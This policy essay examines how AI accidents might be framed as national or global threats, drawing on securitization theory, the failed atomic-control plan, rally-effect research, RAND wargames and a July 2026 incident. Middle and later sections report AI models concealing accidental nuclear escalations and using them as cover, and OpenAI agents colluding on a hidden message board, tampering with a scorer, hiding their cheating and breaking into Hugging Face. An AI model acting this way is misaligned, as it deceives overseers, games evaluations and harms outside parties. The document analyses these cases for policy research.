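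Sears's main finding was that macrosecuritization succeeds or fails depending on whether the great powers agree. The abstract, which the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces, describes the humanity story and the national story as competing for those powers' attention. The powers may reach a consensus if the humanity story prevails, but they put their own power first if the national story does. Macrosecuritization fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". Sears thought three conditions influenced which story won: how stable the balance of power was, how strong the domestic groups behind each story were, and what leaders believed about the threat.

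Some attempts to present a danger as a threat to everyone at least partly succeeded, including those on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. But E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* argues that treating climate change as a security threat turned it into a matter of national interest and hindered joint action.

### The attempt to control the atom

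The fullest example is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. Scientists and policymakers began working on the problem in 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). In November 1945, three months after the destruction of Hiroshima, the United States, Britain and Canada called for international action to "prevent the use of atomic energy for destructive purposes" (National Institute for Public Policy, 2025). They wanted the United Nations to lead the effort, and its General Assembly set up a commission in January 1946.

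That March, an American committee with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer among its advisers proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants itself, because inspectors alone could not reliably stop a country from turning a civilian programme into a military one. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a revised version at the United Nations. On 14 June 1946 Baruch began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead", where "the quick" means the living. This is a very clear statement of the humanity story, and Lewis-Jones's *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* opens with the same line.

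The details of the plan were harder for Moscow to accept. Baruch wanted to punish violators without allowing any great power a veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls afterward. On 1 July, during the talks, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

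Sears's three conditions were all unfavourable. The American monopoly was temporary, so the balance of power was about to change. Scientists who wanted international control lost influence to people who wanted to keep the bomb. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* describes Truman as only half persuaded of international control, and Stalin as apparently never having considered it.

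That post summarises *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears and adds a problem of timing. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened everyone. By the time most of them recognised the danger, countries had built their defences around it and could no longer easily give it up. The same could happen with the grid software. After the blackout, several countries might want to remove it but find they could not keep the power on without it.

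### How much the cases prove

The atomic case does not show whether talk of national survival caused the failure of international control. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. A government that has already decided it needs a weapon will naturally talk this way, so the talk may be a result of the decision. Even two leaders who sincerely feared for humanity would still have had to agree on who gave up what first.

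Comparing cases has the same difficulty. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and they could develop substitutes. The United States gave up biological weapons partly because it did not want its adversaries to acquire them. The story of a threat to all humanity may have succeeded in these cases because countries gave up little by cooperating. The biological weapons treaty is also a doubtful example of success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. Of the three cases Sears studied most closely, the AI case was still unfolding when he wrote.

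Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, write that existing studies struggle to explain why attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change have failed. They attribute this to a general neglect of unsuccessful cases and a habit of explaining each failure separately. Sears's cases are good evidence that framing a threat as national and failing to cooperate tend to occur together, but weaker evidence that a different speech in Washington after a blackout would have changed the result.

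Treating an AI disaster as a threat to all humanity also carries risks. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that this framing could extend the habits of national security to the whole planet, with a powerful few deciding what "humanity" needs. If Washington demanded, in humanity's name, that inspectors enter Chinese data centres while American ones stayed closed, Beijing would see the demand as serving American national security, with some justification.

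### Both stories in American AI policy

American policy documents presented AI both as a national threat and as a threat to everyone well before the incidents of 2026. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 texts from US government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. They also distinguished threat language, used to name an enemy and demand urgent action, from risk language, used to look for underlying causes and recommend precautions.

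Government bodies differed a good deal. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of the report's codings and "regulation" 3.34%, compared with 1.60% and 20.32% in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Most of the technical and scientific texts presented AI as a threat to humanity, including a one-sentence statement from 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

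The counts show what influential people said, but not whether any audience believed them. A long report on military competition will also mention China often, whatever it recommends. The more useful finding is probably that an institution's job influences how it frames an issue. Defence and security bodies tended to speak of threats, while executive departments tended to speak of risks. The Pentagon might therefore describe the blackout differently from the Department of Energy, even if both had the same facts.

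Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is one technical text that framed AI mainly as a matter of national security. Drawing on Sears's work, Futerman criticised this framing. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger AI poses to humanity, while three were about an "existential race" with China. Futerman concluded that Aschenbrenner had chosen the kind of framing that Sears associated with failure. He added that a government that sees being first as a matter of survival would find it hard to use its lead to work on safety.

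One of several objections from readers was that Futerman treated the choice as one between narratives and neglected incentives. A better narrative would not remove the temptation to cheat, which was why Aschenbrenner dismissed a treaty. Futerman admitted that he had missed Aschenbrenner's passage on treaties, but replied that even if a treaty would be unstable, the national narrative isn't necessarily the best alternative, since governments can also regulate AI through ordinary politics. That is a fair reply to the claim that a national project is inevitable, but it doesn't settle what the second official in Washington should do about a rival who keeps developing AI.

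Another reader objected to Futerman's claim that national framing is "definitionally" dangerous. Sears defines macrosecuritization failure to include the lack of an adequate response to the threat, so the failure is bad by definition, but whether national framing leads to it is a question of fact. Futerman agreed that he had worded the point badly and that the definition was slippery. The same reader asked what else could work if neither a pause nor a shared sense of danger was likely, and was increasingly leaning towards Aschenbrenner's side because he saw no alternative.

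The atomic plan failed partly because the United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not promise to go without one until the Americans gave theirs up. Futerman's best argument against pessimism is that nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to give it up first. But one side may be well ahead in chips and models, and an agreement to stop would preserve that lead.

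### A prediction that helps itself come true

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025), Leicht argued that a security takeover of AI was not inevitable. He was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that great powers deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening sabotage. Leicht pointed out that the American government had so far shown little sign of taking over. When President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about its civilian benefits.

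Leicht thought that confident predictions could nonetheless bring about a takeover. Leading AI companies would benefit if security rules kept out new competitors, and defence contractors would gain customers. Safety advocates might win support from Republicans who disliked regulating a commercial product but would agree to regulate a strategic weapon. Others would then adopt the language of security to stay relevant, and money and draft laws would follow. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that AI companies adopted this language when the government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. It argues that the security framing turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions about national survival.

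Leicht foresaw several harms, including a greater risk of war and secrecy that would shut out independent experts and voters. Developers might also neglect safety more in a military race than in a commercial one. He thought the change would be nearly irreversible, because agencies would be reluctant to give up their budgets and companies their contracts.

His evidence is dated, since federal officials have held up the release of several models in 2026. But he also wrote that an external shock could help the security interest overcome the commercial interests and dislike of government spending that were holding securitization back. A rival's accident would be such a shock, and the groups that stood to gain would already have an explanation for it.

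### What securitization can achieve

Treating AI as a security matter can also make it safer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a state may protect everyone while trying to protect only itself. If the US government feared that terrorists would use AI to design a pathogen, it might make developers remove that ability from their models, which would help people in Beijing too. If it ordered companies to guard their model weights against Chinese spies, the weights would also be protected from criminals. They think a government probably has to securitize AI before it can take some strong measures, such as registering and monitoring every AI above a certain capability. A security agency can also keep dangerous methods secret and order a company to stop a project, which an advisory committee cannot do.

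These two researchers think the effect depends more on what a government sees as the threat than on whom it wants to protect. A government that fears losing control of AI will probably take steps that also help its rivals, while one that mainly fears losing to China will probably race. So even an official who cares only about Americans could respond to the blackout by seeking an agreement, if she thought an American system might do the same thing in Ohio.

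Futerman makes a related argument that governments' responses to AI change as they come to understand the stakes. While they think of AI as an ordinary industry, worries about jobs or children's safety may be enough to slow it, as public worries have slowed nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Once they realise that AI could decide which country dominates, they race. If they then realise that AI itself could destroy them, they may cooperate more ambitiously than before. He calls the middle stage a "valley of doom". An accident could leave Washington in that stage if it revealed how powerful Chinese AI had become but not how hard such systems are to control.

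He accepts that national security could be a reason to stop, as *The Manhattan Trap* argued, but he considers this argument fragile. It could fail if American leaders believed their data centres were safe from attack, or that China had hidden data centres that inspectors would not find.

Attempts to securitize an issue also fail quite often. In parts of the United States, economic worries defeated efforts to treat COVID-19 as an emergency that overrode everything else. Farrand, in *Promising security, delivering dependency*, finds that the European Union succeeded in presenting access to computer chips as an existential matter, but building the capacity to make them takes years, which didn't match the talk of urgency. After the blackout, American companies that sell similar software would have strong reasons to oppose any emergency ban that covered them, but less reason to oppose one that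 covered only Chinese software. Commercial resistance could therefore weaken the humanity story more than the national one.

### What decides between the stories

Securitization theorists hold that a claim is more likely to succeed if, roughly, it sounds like a security claim, the speaker has authority, and the threat has features that make it believable (discussed in Stritzel 2007). For an AI accident, the victims' nationality is probably one of those features. Thirty thousand deaths in South Asia would not by themselves show that Americans were in danger, so a US president who called the accident a national threat would have to argue that an American city could be next. If the dead were in Ohio, the argument would be easier, and a rally effect might lift the president's support for a while. If they were in Chengdu, it would be hard to present the accident as a Chinese threat to people outside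 China.

Existing rivalry with China makes it easier to persuade Americans that an AI disaster is a national threat. They have heard for years that China is the competitor in AI, so an official can blame "China" for the blackout in one sentence. Presenting the blackout as a threat to everyone takes longer, because she has to explain how a system could meet its targets and still kill people.

The first official account could matter a great deal for the same reason. Futerman expects that in the days and weeks after a warning shot becomes public, people will argue over what it means, mostly using explanations they had heard before. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people with direct experience of a technology are harder to convince with abstract talk of threats, and that security agencies can control a story by classifying the information behind it. Few Americans would have used the Chinese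 grid software. If the evidence were also secret, they would have little to go on except the official account.

Agreement among experts would provide a competing account. Scientists had real influence over the response to the ozone hole, where the evidence pointed to chemicals that many countries made and used. If American and Chinese engineers both concluded that ordinary testing would have missed the fault in the grid software, a president would find it harder to blame China alone. But the engineers would need the same records to reach that conclusion together. A government that had already adopted the national story would be reluctant to share its records, so a joint inquiry would have to start early.

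## How do publics and decision-makers react when a foreign power causes harm?

A president who called the South Asian blackout a Chinese threat would be counting on voters and officials to turn against China. Researchers have studied how people react to foreign crises for more than fifty years, mostly by looking at whether support for their own leader rises. Simulations are more relevant to an AI accident because the players have to decide how to respond to one.

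### The rally effect

The rally effect is a short-lived rise in support for a leader after an international crisis or attack. The political scientist John Mueller proposed the idea in 1970. The best-known American example is the rise in George W. Bush's approval rating from about 50% to about 90% after the attacks of September 2001.

One explanation for rallies is patriotism. In a crisis, people see the president more as the representative of the country and less as the head of a party. The other is opinion leadership. Opposition politicians fall silent, so voters who usually hear the president criticised hear mostly support. *The Rally Round the Flag Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, a review of the research, finds that both help explain why rallies start and fade.

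Neither would work very well after the blackout. Thirty thousand deaths in a South Asian city would probably not stir much American patriotism, and the opposition might speak up to ask whether the president had let similar software into American power stations.

Rallies also seem to be smaller and rarer than the one in 2001 suggests. According to the same review, leaders can expect a sizable rally only in the most spectacular crises, such as a full-scale war. It adds that scholars have looked hard for leaders who start conflicts to become more popular, with inconsistent results.

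Some of the better evidence comes from crises that happened to break out during a survey, so that researchers could compare people who answered just before with people who answered just after. Seo and Horiuchi (2022), in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, used this general approach to study 46 militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They used 34,118 survey responses from 27 countries. On average, the disputes lowered support for national leaders, though by less in some circumstances.

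Seo and Horiuchi interpret this as a penalty for the leader's decisions, which makes the result hard to apply to the blackout, because nobody in Washington chose it. Terrorist attacks are a closer comparison, because the victims' government did not start them. But they rarely raise trust in leaders either, according to *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders*, an article in The Loop about jihadist attacks. The researchers could measure the effect of the Charlie Hebdo attack in France because the European Social Survey was interviewing people there at the time. They could not do the same for the 2016 truck attack in Nice, so it is unknown whether that attack had a similar effect.

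Similarly, nearly three months after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, most Americans disapproved of how President Trump had handled the conflict, according to *The myth of rally round the flag* (Cassier, 2026). Here too, the president had chosen to act, so people may have been judging his decision more than the Iranian threat.

When rallies do happen, they can last. The encyclopedia article *Rally 'round the flag effect* describes a study of ten countries between 1990 and 2014, which found that rallies lasted for at least the first year of military interventions that cost soldiers' lives. Voters began to punish the governing parties after about four and a half years. Support from the United Nations Security Council added 8 or 9 points to an American president's rally. A president acting against Beijing would not have that support, because China can veto the council's resolutions.

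The same article mentions research that found American presidents from 1953 to 2016 gained about three points when a crisis ended. So a president might gain as much from settling a dispute over the blackout as from prolonging it.

### Hostility to the foreign country

The accident argument depends on hostility toward the country that caused the harm, which even a large rally behind the president would not establish. Americans might think the president had handled the blackout well without feeling any new anger at China, or they might be furious with China and blame the president for having been too soft on it. The poll on the Iran war measured approval of Trump's conduct, and a person can disapprove of that while loathing the Iranian government. The weak evidence for rallies therefore counts only weakly against the accident argument.

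People can also be hostile to China without wanting to race it. An angry voter might want to ban Chinese software or cut off China's supply of chips. She might even want a treaty with very intrusive inspections, because she trusts Beijing so little.

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the United States accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. President Clinton apologised, and his officials blamed an outdated map. The Chinese government rejected this explanation, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China. Many of the protesters believed that the bombing was deliberate, so the case shows that people may not accept that foreign harm was an accident, but not how they react when they do accept it. Despite the public anger, in November the two governments signed an agreement they both wanted on China's entry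 into the World Trade Organization.

A survey experiment could separate these reactions better than history can. Researchers would give randomly chosen groups the same account of the blackout, changing only whether the company was Chinese or American and whether investigators found an unforeseeable fault, a skipped safety test or an order from the government. They would then ask everyone separate questions about China, speeding up American AI and a treaty. If the accident argument describes how the public thinks, support for speeding up should rise most when the company is Chinese and skipped the test. If people mainly fear the technology, nationality should make little difference, and support for a treaty should rise most when the fault was unforeseeable.

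Another version could describe a deliberate act that did unplanned damage. In 2017, for example, the Russian malware NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine but crippled companies in many other countries. People might judge a state that lost control of a weapon more harshly than a company that lost control of a product, for the same damage.

Such an experiment would be limited because it would record what people think after reading only a paragraph. After a real accident, they would soon hear from politicians too, and the opinion-leadership explanation implies that this would influence their opinions a good deal.

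### When officials do not know who did it

Voters have little say in the first week of a crisis, when officials may have to choose a response before they know the cause. In 2025 the research organisation RAND put people in this position in a series of exercises called Day After AGI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.) *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one exercise.

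Each run lasted about two hours. The participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The share of officials varied widely, from one of twelve members in the third group to all eleven in the fourth.

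In the first turn, a huge cyberattack struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks came in from around the world. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were still spreading and had begun to take over factories. Nobody knew their goals.

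The players favoured very different responses depending on the cause:

| Cause of the attack | Response that players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

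The players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help with a rogue AI. Some measures made sense whatever the cause, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. But players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, so a government may act before it knows the cause.

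Players asked for a way to tell whether an AI agent had caused harm by accident or on purpose. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, set up jointly before any crisis. Both requests fit the earlier point that a joint inquiry into the blackout would have to start early.

This exercise is fairly good evidence against the idea that American officials would treat any AI disaster as a reason to confront China. The players wanted China's help even after they were told that an out-of-control machine had killed Americans. But the scenario differs from the blackout in ways that made cooperation more attractive. The agents were still spreading through the world's networks, so China was also in danger and its help was immediately useful, whereas the blackout was over after nine days. The scenario also blamed the agents themselves, though players still wanted to know who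 had made or owned them. If the answer had been a careless company in Shenzhen, some players might have wanted to punish China, some to work with it, and some to do both.

The exercise also cannot show how Beijing would respond to an American request for help. RAND designed it to find out what information and tools officials would want in such a crisis, and its findings come from notes on the discussions. Four runs are enough to show that the cause matters a great deal to experienced people, but too few to estimate how often a real government would choose cooperation, especially since every group faced the unexplained attack first and the rogue AI second.

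### When the other side sees only the damage

The RAND players found out within a week that no government had ordered the attack. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied what happens when one side never finds out. He had three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played one of them against a copy of itself.

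On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted each other's next move, since they would act at the same time. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing its choice with an action one to three steps more severe. The simulation reported the change to that model but showed its opponent only the more severe action.

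Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on a total of 46 turns. The simulation prompted models to consider revealing their accidents, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After an accidental escalation by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias with low reliability of immediate signaling". Payne calls this a textbook case of attribution error, because GPT-5.2 blamed the accident on its opponent's character.

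Some models also treated their own accidents as useful. Claude reasoned that an accident might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear threats, because the other side would see both as part of one plan. GPT-5.2 reasoned that an accident might make it look usefully unpredictable. A government that has caused an accident could likewise be tempted to let a rival believe the accident was deliberate.

But the evidence of attribution error is weaker than it first looks. Opponents were never told which actions were accidents, and they were given several reasons to think about character. One side's briefing described the other leader as "erratic", with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. The simulation also kept a record of occasions when an opponent had gone far beyond its announced intentions and labelled them "significant past deceptions", so an accident could be stored in a model's memory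 as a deception.

The opponents were often right to suspect intent as well. Payne's figures imply that models went well beyond their announced intentions in about 105 of some 650 decisions. At most 46 of those could have been accidents, so a model that always assumed intent would have been right more than half the time. Claude in particular regularly exceeded its announcements, doing so 70% of the time when it chose actions in the middle of the range.

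After another accident by Claude, Gemini complained that its opponent had gone beyond its stated intent in four of the last five turns. Even at the highest accident rate of 15%, the chance of four or more accidents in five turns is only about 1 in 450, so Gemini was justified in thinking that Claude usually meant what it did. But it was wrong to rule out the possibility that one of the four was an accident, and misreading even one move in a nuclear crisis can be disastrous.

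An honest disclosure might not have helped much either. Any attacker can claim afterwards that the attack was an accident, and these opponents had seen many false announcements. After the blackout, Beijing would have the same problem if it offered only a statement. To be believed, it would probably have to hand over the company's records or let foreign engineers examine the software.

Payne's accidents also differ from AI accidents because, when a military order goes wrong, the other side mainly has to judge whether the rival's leaders intended what happened. After the blackout, American officials could accept that nobody meant to cut the power and still think the Chinese company was reckless. The simulation shows how an accident can look like aggression, which would strengthen the case for arming against China, but it doesn't test whether people are too quick to assume carelessness.

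The models are a poor guide to human leaders in other respects. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, whereas no government has used any nuclear weapon since 1945. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against how people are known to reason. He also grants that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings. The developers have since replaced these models with newer ones, which may behave differently.

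### Does danger make players slow down?

Pressure to avoid a final defeat strongly affected GPT-5.2, one of the models in Payne's games. In games with no deadline, it was cautious and lost all four of its games against the other two models. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. On the last turn of one game, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". The second official in Washington reasons similarly when she accepts the dangers of racing because she thinks losing would be worse. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot be sure how much of the change the deadline caused.

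GPT-5.2 never chose an all-out nuclear attack, but accidents twice turned its choices into full-scale nuclear war. In one game it had chosen a final warning, and in the other a limited campaign of nuclear strikes that it described as "controlled". An AI developer that hurries because it believes it can stop just short of disaster is taking a similar risk, since an accident may happen when it has no margin left.

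Human players were more divided about falling behind. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the results of another exercise, which RAND ran six times. Players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, saying it had already reached AGI.

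Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or slow China's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Players also disagreed about the value of reaching AGI first. Those who thought it would give its first owner a large advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures.

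The scenario didn't include an accident, so it can't show whether one would have changed anyone's mind. It does suggest that the blackout would win over the first group only if it convinced them that the technology threatened everyone, or that arriving first was worth less than they had thought. If they took it only as proof that a careless China was close behind, it would confirm their existing view. The exercise also can't separate the effect of these beliefs from that of other differences between the players, such as their jobs or their general attitude to China.

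Some preparations would suit both groups. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), an account of a more recent RAND exercise, lists capabilities that would leave the American government better prepared for advanced AI. They include monitoring of proliferation (the spread of dangerous technology), stronger biological surveillance and early warning, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. A government could use all of these whether it meant to race or to negotiate. More spying on a rival's laboratories, for instance, could help it overtake the rival or check that the rival was keeping a promise.

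The longest-running of these simulations is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies over several imagined years of AI progress. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of the people who ran 43 games over four years. It concludes that races made the simulated world less stable, that international cooperation was crucial for reducing catastrophic risks, and that the interests of companies were hard to reconcile with those of their countries.

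A president would face that difficulty whichever official's advice they followed. A president who decided to hold back after the blackout would still have to get American companies to comply, and one who decided to race could not be sure the companies would take enough precautions.

The facilitators watched many more games than RAND ran of Robot Insurgency or Two Moonshots, but they drew general lessons from that experience, which do not show how a team would respond to one serious accident, whether its own or a rival's. People also take risks in a game that they would not take with real lives, and they know the game will end that day. The games took place before the AI incidents of 2026, so the players had no real case of this kind to remember.

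## What happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026?

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not asked them to do this. The break-in is a real accident to compare with the imagined ones. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it was a clear warning shot.

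### What the agents did

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two people from METR, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the opening of their report, reprinted by beSpacific as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary of the findings with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

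The agents' most common reason for breaking in was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They wrongly feared it would fail them for obvious cheating. Some agents ended their own runs early to gather information for the rest. The agents tried to hide their cheating but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model that the investigators called "highly persistent".

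METR's president, Chris Painter, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in all and that those on the message board had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. He described the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of the agents' more ambitious effort to beat the test.

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It left out how good OpenAI's safeguards were, which matters most for testing premise 1. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, but OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Those two months might mean that monitoring was careless or that such behaviour is hard to notice.

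Other companies' experience is more informative. Anthropic has reported similar incidents in which agents escaped from their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. In the worked example about the blackout, one accident raised the chance that the technology was hazardous from 30% to 58%. If a second company with the same starting odds of being reckless then had an accident, that chance would rise to 81%, and the chance that the first company had been reckless would fall from 71% to 63%. Anthropic's incidents were milder than OpenAI's, so they should change these probabilities less, but in the same direction.

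### Two months later

Much of the American argument took place in September. These were some of the main statements:

| Date | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, on leaving Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic are both acting irresponsibly |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | The whole industry should slow down, but not by more than its lead over China |
| September | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Competition does not justify recklessness |
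| 14 September | President Trump | The fears are exaggerated, and America should stay ahead |
| 30 September | Senator Joni Ernst | America should add safeguards but keep going, because China will not pause |
| 30 September | Senator Ruben Gallego | China is unlikely to let AI agents run wild |

Nobody listed in the table treated the break-in as a reason to speed up, although several people discussed China, which was not involved.

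People were also paying attention to other events. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) begins its account of that month's debate with Coxon's resignation, though it mentions the Hugging Face break-in as the most notable of the earlier incidents. Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a post that was viewed 172 million times. In the same week, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone in the next decade at 10%. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), linked lawmakers' calls for new AI rules to the warnings of two Anthropic researchers.

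Coxon's complaint counts against premise 2, because he had worked at the company with the best reputation for safety and did not think it was acting responsibly. One person's judgement is weak evidence, but he had seen more of both companies than outside reviewers do.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He argued that they could keep training models but should take enough time to make each one safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had done so.

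He gave two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second was the break-in. He worried that within six to twelve months, more capable but no better behaved agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

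1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuous access to its work, much as an employee would have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

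Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the break-in as one company's failure. He pointed to milder incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and said every leading company should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them" (OAI-HF is his abbreviation for the incident). Because Anthropic and OpenAI are close rivals, he could have made the accident argument instead, saying that the break-in showed OpenAI to be reckless and that Anthropic had to win.

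He also had self-interested reasons to say this. Blaming OpenAI's character would have invited questions about Anthropic's own incidents, and an industry-wide scandal strengthened his case for laws he already wanted. But his reading fits the evidence from other companies better than the accident argument does.

Amodei treated China differently. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him predicting that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". He adds that even if those projects avoided such risks, China could dominate democracies militarily. In the same essay, he treats an American accident as evidence about the whole industry but expects Chinese developers to be careless before any comparable Chinese accident has come up.

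That might be the double standard that research on attribution would predict, or it might be a fair judgement, since outside evaluators can see more of what American companies do. Either way, "carefully preventing" is too generous a description of an industry whose agents had just spent days attacking another company.

The worked example shows why Amodei could fear China more after an American accident without contradicting himself. Suppose our own careful side has the accident. The chance that the technology is hazardous then rises to 87%, which raises the risk from everyone's next system:

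| | Before our accident | After our accident |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from the rival | 18.2% | 31.8% |
| Risk from our own careful project | 10.4% | 26.2% |
| Difference | 7.8 points | 5.5 points |

A Chinese victory now looks more dangerous, but the danger of an American victory has risen more. On these numbers, an accident on our own side weakens the case for racing, even if we remain certain that we are the careful side. If the accident also made us doubt that, the case would weaken further.

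### How long could America slow down?

According to Bauschard, Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If American companies are nine months ahead and slow down by a year, China would end up three months ahead. But Amodei also thought that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. If the lead is only a few months, America can get that much time only by reaching an agreement with China or slowing China down.

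Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei proposed slowing AI development and asked Washington to keep advanced AI chips and chip-making machinery out of China, and to act against smugglers and Chinese use of data centres abroad. The next day, Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

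Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that computing power is a better measure of America's AI lead over China than a few months of research. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI does more of the research, extra computing power increasingly amounts to extra researchers and faster experiments, so America could catch up quickly if it had to. It could also run more AI workers across the economy and the military. Parrack considers ways the argument could fail, such as export controls breaking down, or China pooling its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate.

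If Parrack is right, premise 4 matters less, because the United States would not need to race now to stay ahead. *America First* goes further and asks whether the United States could slow down without any agreement, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. Both arguments depend on China staying well behind in chips. They would do little to reassure someone who thinks China can copy American models or find a method that needs much less computing power.

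### Altman, Trump and the critics

Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed Amodei's essay. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Altman also slowed OpenAI's development and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". This is notable because he had told senators in 2023 that regulation might let China move faster. It is also what one would expect from the head of the company whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, and saying it put him at little disadvantage once his main competitor had called for a slowdown too.

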